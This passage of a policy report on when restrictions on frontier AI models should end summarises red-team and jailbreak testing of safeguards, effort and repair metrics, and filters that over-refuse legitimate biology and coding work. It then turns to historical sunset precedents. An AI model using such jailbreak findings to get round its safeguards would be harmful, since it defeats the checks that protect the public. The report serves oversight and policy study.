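| Measure | Definition | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Hours a skilled team needs to get dangerous help that a named public model wouldn't give | No such help in 500 hours of outside testing |
| Speed of repair | Time from first misuse to detection, and from detection to a working block | 90% of test attacks detected within a day and blocked within three |
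| Refusals | Share of a fixed sample of legitimate requests that the filters block | At most 2% for hospital security teams |
| Verification | Share of false applications that succeed and of honest ones that fail | None of 100 false applications succeeds, and at most five of 100 honest ones fail |

A developer has to pass all four tests with the same version of the safeguards. Otherwise it could pass the effort test with a filter that blocks nearly everything, then loosen the filter to pass the refusal test.

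Testing verification means submitting applications with forged credentials and checking whether approved users share or sell their access. Anthropic and OpenAI have described their entry requirements in some detail, but those descriptions include no results from such tests. The model can't verify users itself, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

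### Cyber results

The most serious kind of bypass is a universal jailbreak, which Davies (2025) describes in *State of Jailbreaks* as a recipe that consistently gets harmful, accurate information out of a model over many exchanges. Davies leads the AISI team that tests models' safeguards by attacking them.

Anthropic has published several tests of Fable's cyber safeguards. The June figures below come from SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* and the September ones from the system card for Fable 5.1.

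| Model | Tester and method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | Anthropic's automated attacker, with 400 turns and the chance to back up after a block | 5.4% of attacks succeeded, against 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 (June) | Public bounty, with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on a single task |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | Trajectory Labs, with 74 hours and over 6,500 requests aimed at exploits for known flaws | No complete exploit from Fable alone |
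| Fable 5.1 (September) | 10a Labs, with over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable as a weapon |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | Gray Swan's automated attacker, with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two dual-use questions |

These results are good but less conclusive than they look. If a team finds jailbreaks at a constant rate, 74 hours without one only rules out, at 95% confidence, an average search time of less than about 25 hours (74 divided by three, the same rule that applies to a group of users who cause no harm). The average could still be about 25 hours, and a criminal group could easily spend that long searching.

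Trajectory Labs obtained an exploit in four sessions, but each time a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well without Fable, though the system card reports no test of this. Because attackers can use several models, a tester should compare what attackers can achieve with and without the public model.

The 5.4% figure is for mostly simple tasks, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. It later changed the tasks and found that Fable 5.1 resisted jailbreaks about as well as Fable 5.

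Government testers have had more success against other models. By May, Davies's team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Tips are much less than a complete exploit, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than Anthropic's.

Safeguards can improve quickly. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, for some kinds of request. Davies says the time required rose from about ten minutes to about seven hours, and attributes the increase to engineering work. Differences in general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable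 successor will be safer, and should repeat the tests for each release.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested Fable 5's safeguards in June, before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no hours or success rates from CAISI's tests, so nobody could use that verdict to check whether the safeguards met a pass mark.

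### Biology results

There is much less public evidence about the biology safeguards, although they withhold a lot. In June, Anthropic judged that, without them, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these results from Anthropic's system card. None of the teams' reports scored above three out of ten for feasibility, so even with the model's help, the teams fell well short of a workable plan.

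Davies reported in December 2025 that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. In biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, AISI also found dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks. Davies's figures predate Fable 5 by six months, so they are a poor guide to its safeguards.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it retrained the filter, which then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company checked that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it does not give the number of dangerous requests that got through before or after the change.

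Outsiders therefore know that the filter interrupts users much less often, but not whether it also lets more misuse through. A sunset condition for biology should require figures for both. It also needs a stricter pass mark than one for hacking, because a single successful attack could do far more harm and nobody could issue a patch.

### Refusals of legitimate work

Attackers are rare, so a broad filter mostly stops innocent people. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the filter catches every one. If it interrupts 5% of all sessions, only one interruption in 500 stops an attacker.

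Safeguards can also make a model worse at ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model, and Anthropic thinks the safeguards probably lowered Fable's score, because Opus 4.8 handled the tasks that the filters blocked.

Professional biologists lose the most from the filter. In August, Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development. These biologists need verified access even if the filter improves for everyone else.

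Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the broad filters by arguing that the realistic alternative to Fable was using Opus for everything. This argument is convincing for most users, since a filter that interrupts 5% of their work leaves them with the better model for the other 95%. It is much less convincing for a security team whose work is mostly the kind the filters block.

Users can report only the wrongful refusals they notice, and an outside reviewer would have trouble measuring refusals that the developer disguises as ordinary answers. Anthropic initially hid one set of Fable 5's safeguards, one that did not cover cyber or biology, and apologised within days. In the apology, reproduced in Willison (2026), the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. But it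 concluded that hiding the safeguards had been the wrong choice.

### Was one weakness too many?

The June export order followed a single report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. When the order arrived, Fable had been public for three days, and outsiders couldn't tell how widely the bypass method worked. Only those safeguards kept the public from a model that could write exploits for most of the Firefox flaws in Anthropic's test. On this view, officials should treat any bypass as a failure until someone shows it is harmless.

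ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reported that Anthropic had called the jailbreak narrow from the start. Anthropic then gave other models the same work. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

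Probably no developer could meet a standard that allowed no weaknesses. Davies's team had broken every system it tested, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully immune. The government accepted a lower standard, lifting the order after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases.

The alternative standard, that a model should give no more help than other tools, also has a weakness. The published comparison covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and someone else might have used the same method to get something worse. Anthropic concluded that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it had a commercial interest in that conclusion because Mythos was its own product and was off the market.

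Measuring the extra help a bypass gives is still the better basis for a sunset condition, provided that independent testers push each bypass as far as they can and compare the results with a named public model. A pause of a few days for that testing would be reasonable, but shutting the model down worldwide for 18 days was excessive if Anthropic's comparison is right.

Anthropic admitted that the new filter also flagged more harmless coding requests, and *Fable's return and fallout* describes complaints in July about restricted coding and censored answers to basic biology questions.

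Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have scored as serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

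An agreed scale would help settle disputes like the one in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, where a hacker claimed a jailbreak shortly after launch and Anthropic denied that it was a real one. Developers and critics could still disagree about which level is acceptable. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical" (level 4) jailbreak of Fable 5.1, but a level 3 jailbreak could also be unacceptable. A sunset condition should therefore state the highest level it allows and name someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

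### Detection, repair and users' privacy

Anthropic has promised to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock and to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the most severe kind of jailbreak. It sets no deadline for confirming the severity or finishing the repair. In June it trained and released the new filter within 18 days, with government officials involved throughout.

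Developers find some misuse only afterwards, by looking for patterns in stored conversations. Fable 5 therefore came with a requirement that Anthropic keep users' data for 30 days, according to Mowshowitz. This is a problem for hospitals, banks and law firms, which may have promised their own clients that no outside company will store their information. Some of these organizations are among the defenders who most need a strong model.

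In September Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated checks for misuse still run, but by default the customer does any human review. This should work well against a stolen account or a rogue employee, but less well if the whole organisation is malicious, so it depends on careful vetting of who may use it.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn, and let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention until the system was ready. This presumably made it harder to detect any misuse by those customers afterwards. A test of detection speed should therefore cover customers under each kind of data agreement, since a good average could hide a group that nobody is monitoring.

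### Why this doesn't work for open weights

Fable's filters are separate programs on servers that Anthropic controls. A developer that releases a model's weights loses control of every downloaded copy. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without filters and retrain it not to refuse requests. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

Three of the four measures therefore no longer apply once the weights are public. Repairs can't reach the copies, so there is no repair time to measure. Refusals matter little because users can switch them off, and there is no one to verify. Only the effort measure still applies, and it has to include the effort of removing the safeguards.

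A developer that wants to publish weights should assume that attackers will have the model with no safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, this is the version that succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, regardless of how well Fable 5.1 did in its tests. The decision then depends on whether attackers can already get an equivalent model and whether defenders are ready for it.

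## Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

Every sunset condition needs a decider to judge whether it has been met, and a default that applies on expiry if the decider does nothing. In 2026, developers and the US government made nearly all such decisions about AI models, and each had its own reasons to keep or end a restriction.

### Four possible deciders

| Decider | Knowledge | Interests | Accountability |
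|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows its own model, safeguards and users best | Sells access, guards its lead, fears blame for an attack | Can rewrite its own terms |
| Government agency | Can test several companies' models and read secret intelligence | May want the first look; fears blame for an attack | Courts and lawmakers, if they can see the evidence |
| Independent panel | Depends on what others show it | Little direct stake, if its funding is independent | Its published reasons |
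| Legislature | Knows least about any model, but can summon witnesses | Voters, donors and lobbyists on both sides | Elections |

A developer knows more about its own model than about how much progress defenders have made. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, add that commercial pressure and the pace of the work can leave even a well-meaning developer with blind spots.

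An agency has a wider view, but outsiders often can't check its reasoning. In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models, according to Stan. They argued that keeping it secret entrenches the biggest developers.

A panel has the fewest conflicts of interest but also the least information. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, say developers limit outside access because they fear theft and leaks, which leaves evaluators without what they need. They distinguish six kinds of access, from sending a model queries to inspecting its internals. A panel that only has to check whether a substitute exists could do most of that by giving the restricted model and its rival the same tasks, which exposes much less than handing over the weights.

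The bigger problem is that a panel may have no power. The National Research Council's 1996 study of encryption, for example, had no immediate effect on policy. For a panel to decide anything, the access terms have to specify what happens after it reports a finding. The restriction could end, for instance, 30 days after the panel finds a substitute, unless the developer publishes a rebuttal.

A legislature is too slow to judge individual models, but it can set a maximum term for restricted access and a default that neither the developer nor the agency can change, and leave the facts of each case to someone better informed. Without a law, a developer could commit to similar terms in its contracts with partners, but it could still change the terms for everyone else.

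### Who gains from keeping a restriction, and who from ending it

Partners with early access have an advantage over competitors without it. A security company that can offer its customers the best model has little reason to ask the developer to admit its rivals.

Large developers also benefit from restricting access. Leicht points out in *Cut Off* that unrestricted access lets rivals train cheaper models on a leading model's answers, leaving the developer perhaps six months to recover its costs. Computing power is also scarce, so a developer that can't serve every customer may find a security restriction a convenient way to ration access. Because the shortage may outlast the danger, the terms should require a developer to say whether it is withholding a model for safety or for lack of capacity.

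Agencies that get access to a model before others may want the restriction to last. Intelligence services keep some software flaws secret so that they can use them, and Leicht suggests that the NSA would want to know which of these flaws a new model can find, before everyone repairs them. Leicht also expects the US government to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes with allies, such as trade negotiations. If it does, officials would have a reason unrelated to attackers for keeping a restriction.

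Start-ups, security firms outside the programme and allied governments gain if restricted access ends early. So do attackers who have no substitute for the model. The developer may gain or lose, since it could earn more from selling the model to everyone than from selling it to a small group of partners.

The people who benefit from a restriction already talk to whoever decides whether to keep it, while many who would benefit from ending it don't know what the model could do for them. This imbalance matters most when nobody is required to act.

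### Choosing the default

A restriction can either lapse unless someone renews it with published reasons, or stay in place until someone lifts it. Which rule is better depends on how much harm would come from ending a restriction too early and how much from keeping it too long.

Let p be the chance that the restriction is still needed when nobody has acted. Let H be the harm from a year without a needed restriction, and C the harm from a year with an unneeded one. The expected harm is p × H if the restriction lapses and (1 − p) × C if it stays, so letting it lapse is better when p is below C/(C + H). If H is four times C, the cut-off is 20%.

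The default also affects p, because silence means different things under the two rules. Suppose there is an even chance that a restriction is still needed. Under the first rule, its holder has to act to keep it. Say the holder renews 95% of needed restrictions and, out of self-interest, 60% of needless ones. If the holder doesn't renew, the chance that the restriction was needed is only 11%:

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.11

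Under the second rule, a restriction stays in place until someone acts to end it. Suppose a restriction is initially as likely to be needed as not, and officials lift 30% of needless restrictions and, by mistake, 5% of needed ones. A restriction that they have not lifted then has a 58% chance of being needed, only slightly above the initial 50%.

These figures are invented, but the difference between the rules should hold generally. Whoever maintains a restriction has the information and the motive to defend it, so if they don't, that is good evidence that the restriction can be lifted. Failure to lift a restriction is weaker evidence that it is still needed, because people may just have been busy.

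The case for letting a restriction lapse weakens as the harm from a wrongful lapse (H) grows. If a wrongful lapse were 100 times as harmful as a needless year of restriction, the cut-off would be about 1%, and 11% would be far too high. So for restrictions on help with making a pathogen, or on publishing weights, requiring a named person to decide publicly is safer than an automatic lapse.

### What sunset clauses have done in law

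Colorado passed the first general state sunset law in 1976. It set dates on which state agencies would close unless they could justify their existence. About three dozen states had such laws by the early 1980s, but roughly a third had repealed or suspended them by 1990. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and most of the agencies survived.

Texas kept its system, which reviews most agencies about every 12 years. The state has closed or merged more than 80 of them and changed many others. A permanent staff reviews the agencies and reports to the legislature before it votes, which probably explains part of the difference.

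Texas also illustrates the risk of closing agencies by default unless the legislature renews them. In 2017 the legislature adjourned without renewing several licensing boards, including the one for doctors, because politicians were using the renewal bill as leverage in a dispute over other laws. The governor had to call a special session to save the boards. If renewing an important restriction on an AI model required a vote, the restriction could become a bargaining chip in the same way.

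Expiry dates have a worse record in surveillance law. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It then repeatedly renewed the other two, including section 215, which let investigators demand business records.

The public didn't know during those renewals that the NSA was using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed it in June 2013. The power lapsed for a day at the next deadline, in June 2015, before Congress renewed it without bulk collection. Under the new law, phone companies would keep the records, and the agency could request particular ones with a court's approval. The section lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress didn't renew it, although the agency could still use it in older investigations.

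The deadlines before 2013 changed very little. The 2015 deadline helped force a reform because legislators by then knew what they were renewing and had an alternative to vote for. An appeals court had also ruled the bulk collection unlawful that May, so the deadline was not the only cause.

Legal scholars disagree about how much temporary laws achieve. Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that they suit new and poorly understood problems, because lawmakers can act quickly and decide again when they know more. Rebecca Kysar, who studied temporary tax breaks, argued that each expiry gives politicians another chance to extract support from businesses that want a renewal. Congress renewed the research tax credit more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015.

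Both arguments apply to AI models. A second decision is valuable because decision-makers know little when a restriction begins, but approved partners would lobby at every renewal. Requiring published evidence gives excluded organisations something to contest, even though it won't stop the lobbying.

### The blurring of civilian GPS

In March 1990, the US military began degrading the GPS signal available to civilians. The technique, called Selective Availability, altered the satellites' clock signals in a coded way that military receivers could undo. A civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres.

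The blurring of civilian GPS signals got in the military's way within months. Troops sent to the Gulf were short of military receivers and used civilian ones, so the government switched the blurring off in September 1990 and restored it in July 1991. Civilians also got round it by using ground stations at known positions to measure the error and broadcast corrections. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, an official briefing from 2000, says this gave an accuracy of 1 to 7 metres.

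Congress was the first to set a default. The text in UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred the Pentagon from blurring the GPS signal after 1 May 1996 unless it sent two committees a plan for replacing the blurring. The plan had to cover ways of denying GPS to hostile forces without hindering civilians, and military equipment that resisted jamming, with a date by which each could be working. But submitting a plan was enough to avoid the ban, and the blurring continued after the deadline.

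The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy*, published on 29 March 1996, announced an "intention" to stop blurring civilian GPS signals within a decade, while giving the armed forces time to prepare. From 2000, the president would decide each year whether to continue the blurring, after a recommendation from the Secretary of Defense. The policy set a date for these reviews to begin but no binding end date, so the blurring would not have ended automatically in 2006.

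The first yearly review led to the decision to end the blurring. Secretary of Defense William Cohen recommended this on 26 April 2000. Memos released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) quote his view that the blurring had "minimal military utility", far outweighed by the benefits of better civilian GPS. President Clinton signed the order on 28 April, and the blurring stopped on the night of 1–2 May, almost six years before the deadline.

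Clinton (2000) said in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that the military had by then demonstrated it could block GPS in a single region. It no longer had to make every civilian receiver in the world less accurate to deny the signal to one enemy.

According to the memos, Clinton's advisers also hoped that a better free signal would discourage Europe from building its own system, Galileo. Europe built it anyway, and Galileo began service in 2016. Restricting something that allies depend on gives them a reason to build a substitute, and lifting the restriction later may not stop them.

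The government also kept the means to bring the blurring back. According to the talking points, the United States did not intend ever to use it again, but Clinton ordered the Pentagon to do nothing that would prevent its return. The government's page *Selective Availability* says the resulting uncertainty worried civilian users around the world. The uncertainty lasted until September 2007, when the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature.

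The Commerce Department's option to reimpose its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models creates a similar uncertainty for customers.

### Satellite images after 2020

American companies need a licence from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, to photograph the Earth from space. For years the licences carried permanent conditions, such as limits on how sharp the images could be. By 2020 American radar satellites could not take images with a resolution finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign firms sold images at 0.24 metres, according to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020).

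The agency first proposed sorting satellites by how much risk they posed. Companies objected that nearly all of them would count as high-risk. The final rule, in force since 20 July 2020, sorts them by what customers can already buy.

| Tier | Who else offers similar images | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources outside the US licensing system, such as foreign firms | Only those that the law requires |
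| 2 | Only other US-licensed companies | Must obey temporary orders to limit imaging; needs consent to photograph other spacecraft in detail |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as tier 2, plus possible temporary conditions |

The rule's test is whether one company's images are a "market substitute" for another's, based on sharpness, how often the satellite returns and other features. A company may submit its own evidence. As foreign firms improve, satellites move to a lower tier and have fewer restrictions, but an official still has to decide to move them. NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023) set out benchmarks for foreign systems, which companies could use to check their tier.

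NOAA saw that if American firms may sell something only after a foreign firm does, they can never be better than "tied for first place", so the temporary conditions on tier 3 end even if no competitor appears. These conditions are meant to give the government time to protect itself from a capability that will probably spread anyway. The usual argument for restricting an AI model is very similar.

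The renewal procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020):

1. A condition lasts up to one year from when the government first gets suitable images from the satellite.
2. The Commerce Department warns the Defense and State departments 90 days before it expires, and they have 30 days to ask for an extension.
3. The company must hear of the request at least 60 days before the expiry date.
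4. Commerce can extend the condition twice, by up to a year each time.
5. Any further extension needs a request from the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State, who can't delegate it.

At first, Commerce has to accept the other departments' judgement that a condition is necessary. To get an extension, those departments have to show Commerce that the risk is still specific and compelling and that nothing less restrictive would work.

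The rule also has a default for new applicants. If Commerce hasn't decided within 60 days, the company can ask for its licence, and the department must grant it within three days unless it has specific, credible evidence that the company won't comply or the two sides agree to more time. Applicants for verified access have no such default if Anthropic misses its target times.

The first conditions reached the three-year limit on 19 July 2023. NOAA removed 39 of them, including all the temporary ones on one common type of radar, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023). A few remained at the Secretary of Defense's request, and the Secretary must revalidate them every year.

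A Commerce official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the Pentagon had not made a compelling case for keeping the conditions that the licensing office removed. The office gave no detailed list of them because it sets conditions for each company separately. Outsiders know that the office removed most of the restrictions, but they can't judge whether it kept the right ones.

These conditions lasted as long as they could without a cabinet member's personal request. The government may have needed all three years to adapt, or departments may treat a maximum as the normal term. Whoever writes an AI restriction should assume it will run for the longest period that routine renewals allow.

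### The temporary export class 0Y521

The Commerce Department created export class 0Y521 in 2012 for items that its control list doesn't yet cover but that could give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Exporting these items to any country except Canada requires a licence.

A classification lasts one year. Unless the department renews it or assigns the item to a permanent class, the item moves to the general category for goods that mostly need no licence. The department can renew it twice, for a year each time, but only if the United States has proposed the same control to other supplier countries. For any extension beyond three years, the under secretary in charge of export controls must find that it serves national security or foreign policy.

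In January 2020 the department used this class for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. It renewed the control a year later.

The renewal test makes sense because one country's control becomes less effective once others sell the same thing. But the United States only has to make a proposal, and the American control can continue even if other countries refuse it. The item can also move to a permanent class, so a short term doesn't guarantee that the restriction will end soon.

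Even so, everyone can see what 0Y521 covers and when the control will lapse, which was not true of the department's private letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

### What helped these restrictions end

The GPS decision was easier because the military had a replacement before it gave anything up. The 2015 surveillance reform also offered the NSA another way to get the records it needed. The satellite rule gave the government up to three years to find its own protection, though there is no public account of what it found.

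The Pentagon also had to take a position by a set date. Its assessment started the GPS review, and it had to justify each extension of the satellite conditions to another department. An agency can often keep a restriction by saying nothing, but these procedures prevented that.

In both cases the restriction had already lost much of its effect, because civilians could correct the GPS error and foreign firms sold sharper radar images than American firms were allowed to. These examples are therefore weak evidence on whether a review would end a restriction that still worked well but did more harm than good. The government could also bring the GPS blurring back, and it could still order satellite companies in tiers 2 and 3 to limit imaging in an emergency, but nobody has that kind of control over published weights.

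For a hosted AI model, the closest equivalent to regional jamming is cutting off one abusive customer or blocking one dangerous kind of request while everyone else keeps access. The terms of a restriction could borrow from Congress's 1996 demand and state from the first day what protection will replace the restriction and when that protection should work. They should also require a test of the protection, since in 1996 a plan alone was enough to keep the blurring going.

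## How oversight of risky biological research was relaxed, replaced or kept

Some American controls on risky biological research have been relaxed, some have been replaced and others have largely been kept. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, issued rules for gene-splicing experiments in 1976 and had exempted most of those experiments by 1981. A pause on certain bird flu studies was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. A pause on funding work that makes pathogens more dangerous was replaced by case-by-case review in 2017 and then by a ban in 2026. The list of pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only with government approval is due for review every two years, but it has shrunk by only about a quarter.

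### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, scientists began joining genetic material from different species to make recombinant DNA, usually so that a bacterium would copy it. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up a dangerous gene and escape from the laboratory.

In July 1974, according to *Trust in Science*, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The other combined such self-copying DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer.

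Berg's committee also stated when the pause should end. Its letter, quoted in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 history by Talbot, an NIH official, asked scientists to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". Either condition was enough, and containing the experiments was much easier than showing that they were safe. In February 1975, after a seven-month pause, about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and recommended going ahead with most of the experiments in suitably contained laboratories.

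NIH issued its Guidelines in mid-1976, with stricter conditions than the Asilomar meeting had recommended, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The Guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary hospital laboratory (P1) to airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria progressively less likely to survive outside the laboratory. Each type of experiment required a particular combination of the two, and NIH prohibited a few experiments.

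Following the Guidelines was a condition of NIH funding, and other federal agencies soon adopted them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. NIH could therefore change its rules without waiting for Congress.

NIH soon had evidence for changing its guidelines. Most experiments used K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH also paid for direct tests. In one, from 1979, scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. The virus infects mice easily, but the bacteria carrying its DNA hardly ever caused an infection.

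Talbot wrote that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without anyone demonstrating a hazard. If a million clones caused no harm, the rule used earlier for AI partners would suggest that at most about three in a million are harmful, but only if somebody would have noticed the harm. The tests on K-12 itself are better evidence, because scientists had made many of the clones under containment.

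In December 1978 NIH added a procedure that let anyone propose changes to the Guidelines. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the committee voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. The committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public attitudes or the environment. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the new Guidelines also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them.

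NIH then revised the rules about every three months. These were the main changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for experiments in general; lowest-risk classes exempt |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 experiments; many K-12 researchers notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for experiments with more kinds of host cell |
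| July 1981 | K-12 experiments exempt |
| April 1982 | Rules simplified but still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

According to Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, about 80% of studies used K-12. The July 1981 exemption probably covered slightly less than that share of the field, because some K-12 work, such as large-scale production, stayed under the rules.

The committee did not approve every proposal to loosen the Guidelines. In April 1981 two biologists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed making them a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group disagreed, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained mandatory.

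By then the committee had much less to do, but in 1983 and 1984 it agreed to start reviewing experiments that put new genes into patients, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approval of those experiments to the Food and Drug Administration. In 1997 NIH gave up its power to approve them but kept a smaller committee to discuss new kinds of treatment. In 2019 NIH renamed the committee, ended its review of individual trials and broadened its advisory role.

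The Guidelines are still in force after 50 years. In August 2026 NIH published a draft replacement that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens, while cutting paperwork for low-risk work (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). For example, institutions would promise compliance every four years and would no longer have to send NIH annual updates on their safety committees (NIH comparison, 2026). The public could comment until 19 October, and NIH had not announced a final version by early December.

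### The 60-day pause on bird flu research

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions that passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as humans.

That December, an American advisory board recommended that the two groups publish their results without the full methods, and that only scientists who needed the details receive them. This resembled what AI companies now call trusted access. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. The board changed its advice in March, and journals had published both papers in full by the end of June.

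On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, to give governments and the public time to discuss them. The 60 days ended on 20 March, but the researchers did not resume. The February meeting had advised them to continue the pause, and governments were still working out what safety rules to require.

Forty scientists announced the end of the pause on 23 January 2013, after 369 days. They argued that the pause had served its purpose in some countries, where governments had reviewed their safety rules. They also argued that the research was urgent because the virus might evolve the same abilities in nature. They asked colleagues who worked in the United States or had US funding to wait until the US government set its conditions, which it did about a month later.

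The pause therefore ended because governments had written rules that the researchers judged good enough, without any evidence that the viruses had become less dangerous. Sixty days was long enough to hold a meeting but far too short for several governments to agree on laboratory standards. The researchers also hadn't named anyone to decide what should happen after the 60 days.

### The gain-of-function pause of 2014

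Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger traits, such as the ability to spread more easily. On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked researchers to pause existing projects voluntarily.

Accidents in government laboratories had alarmed officials that summer. Dozens of workers might have come into contact with live anthrax, a laboratory had shipped a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and somebody had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they showed that even well-funded laboratories make serious mistakes.

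The pause initially affected about 20 projects. NIH later let around half of them continue, including some that adapted the MERS virus to mice so that scientists could test treatments.

In January 2017, the White House told agencies that they could lift the pause once they had adopted a suitable review process. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted one and lifted the pause on 19 December, 38 months after it began. From then on, a departmental panel would review any proposal that seemed likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The panel could recommend funding the work, changing it or turning it down.

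The panel reviewed only "a handful" of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to the libertarian magazine *Reason* (2025). Press reports in 2021 put the number at three. Very little research may have been dangerous enough to need review, or NIH may have sent the panel too few proposals. *Reason* favours the second explanation, citing coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, China, that NIH funded and the panel never saw. NIH's leaders maintained that those experiments did not meet the definition. The panel worked largely in private, so outsiders had little way to tell which explanation was right.

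The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. President Trump replaced it with an executive order on 5 May 2025, the day before it would have applied. Biosafety staff had spent that year preparing for rules that the government "introduced, and then quickly rescinded" (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025).

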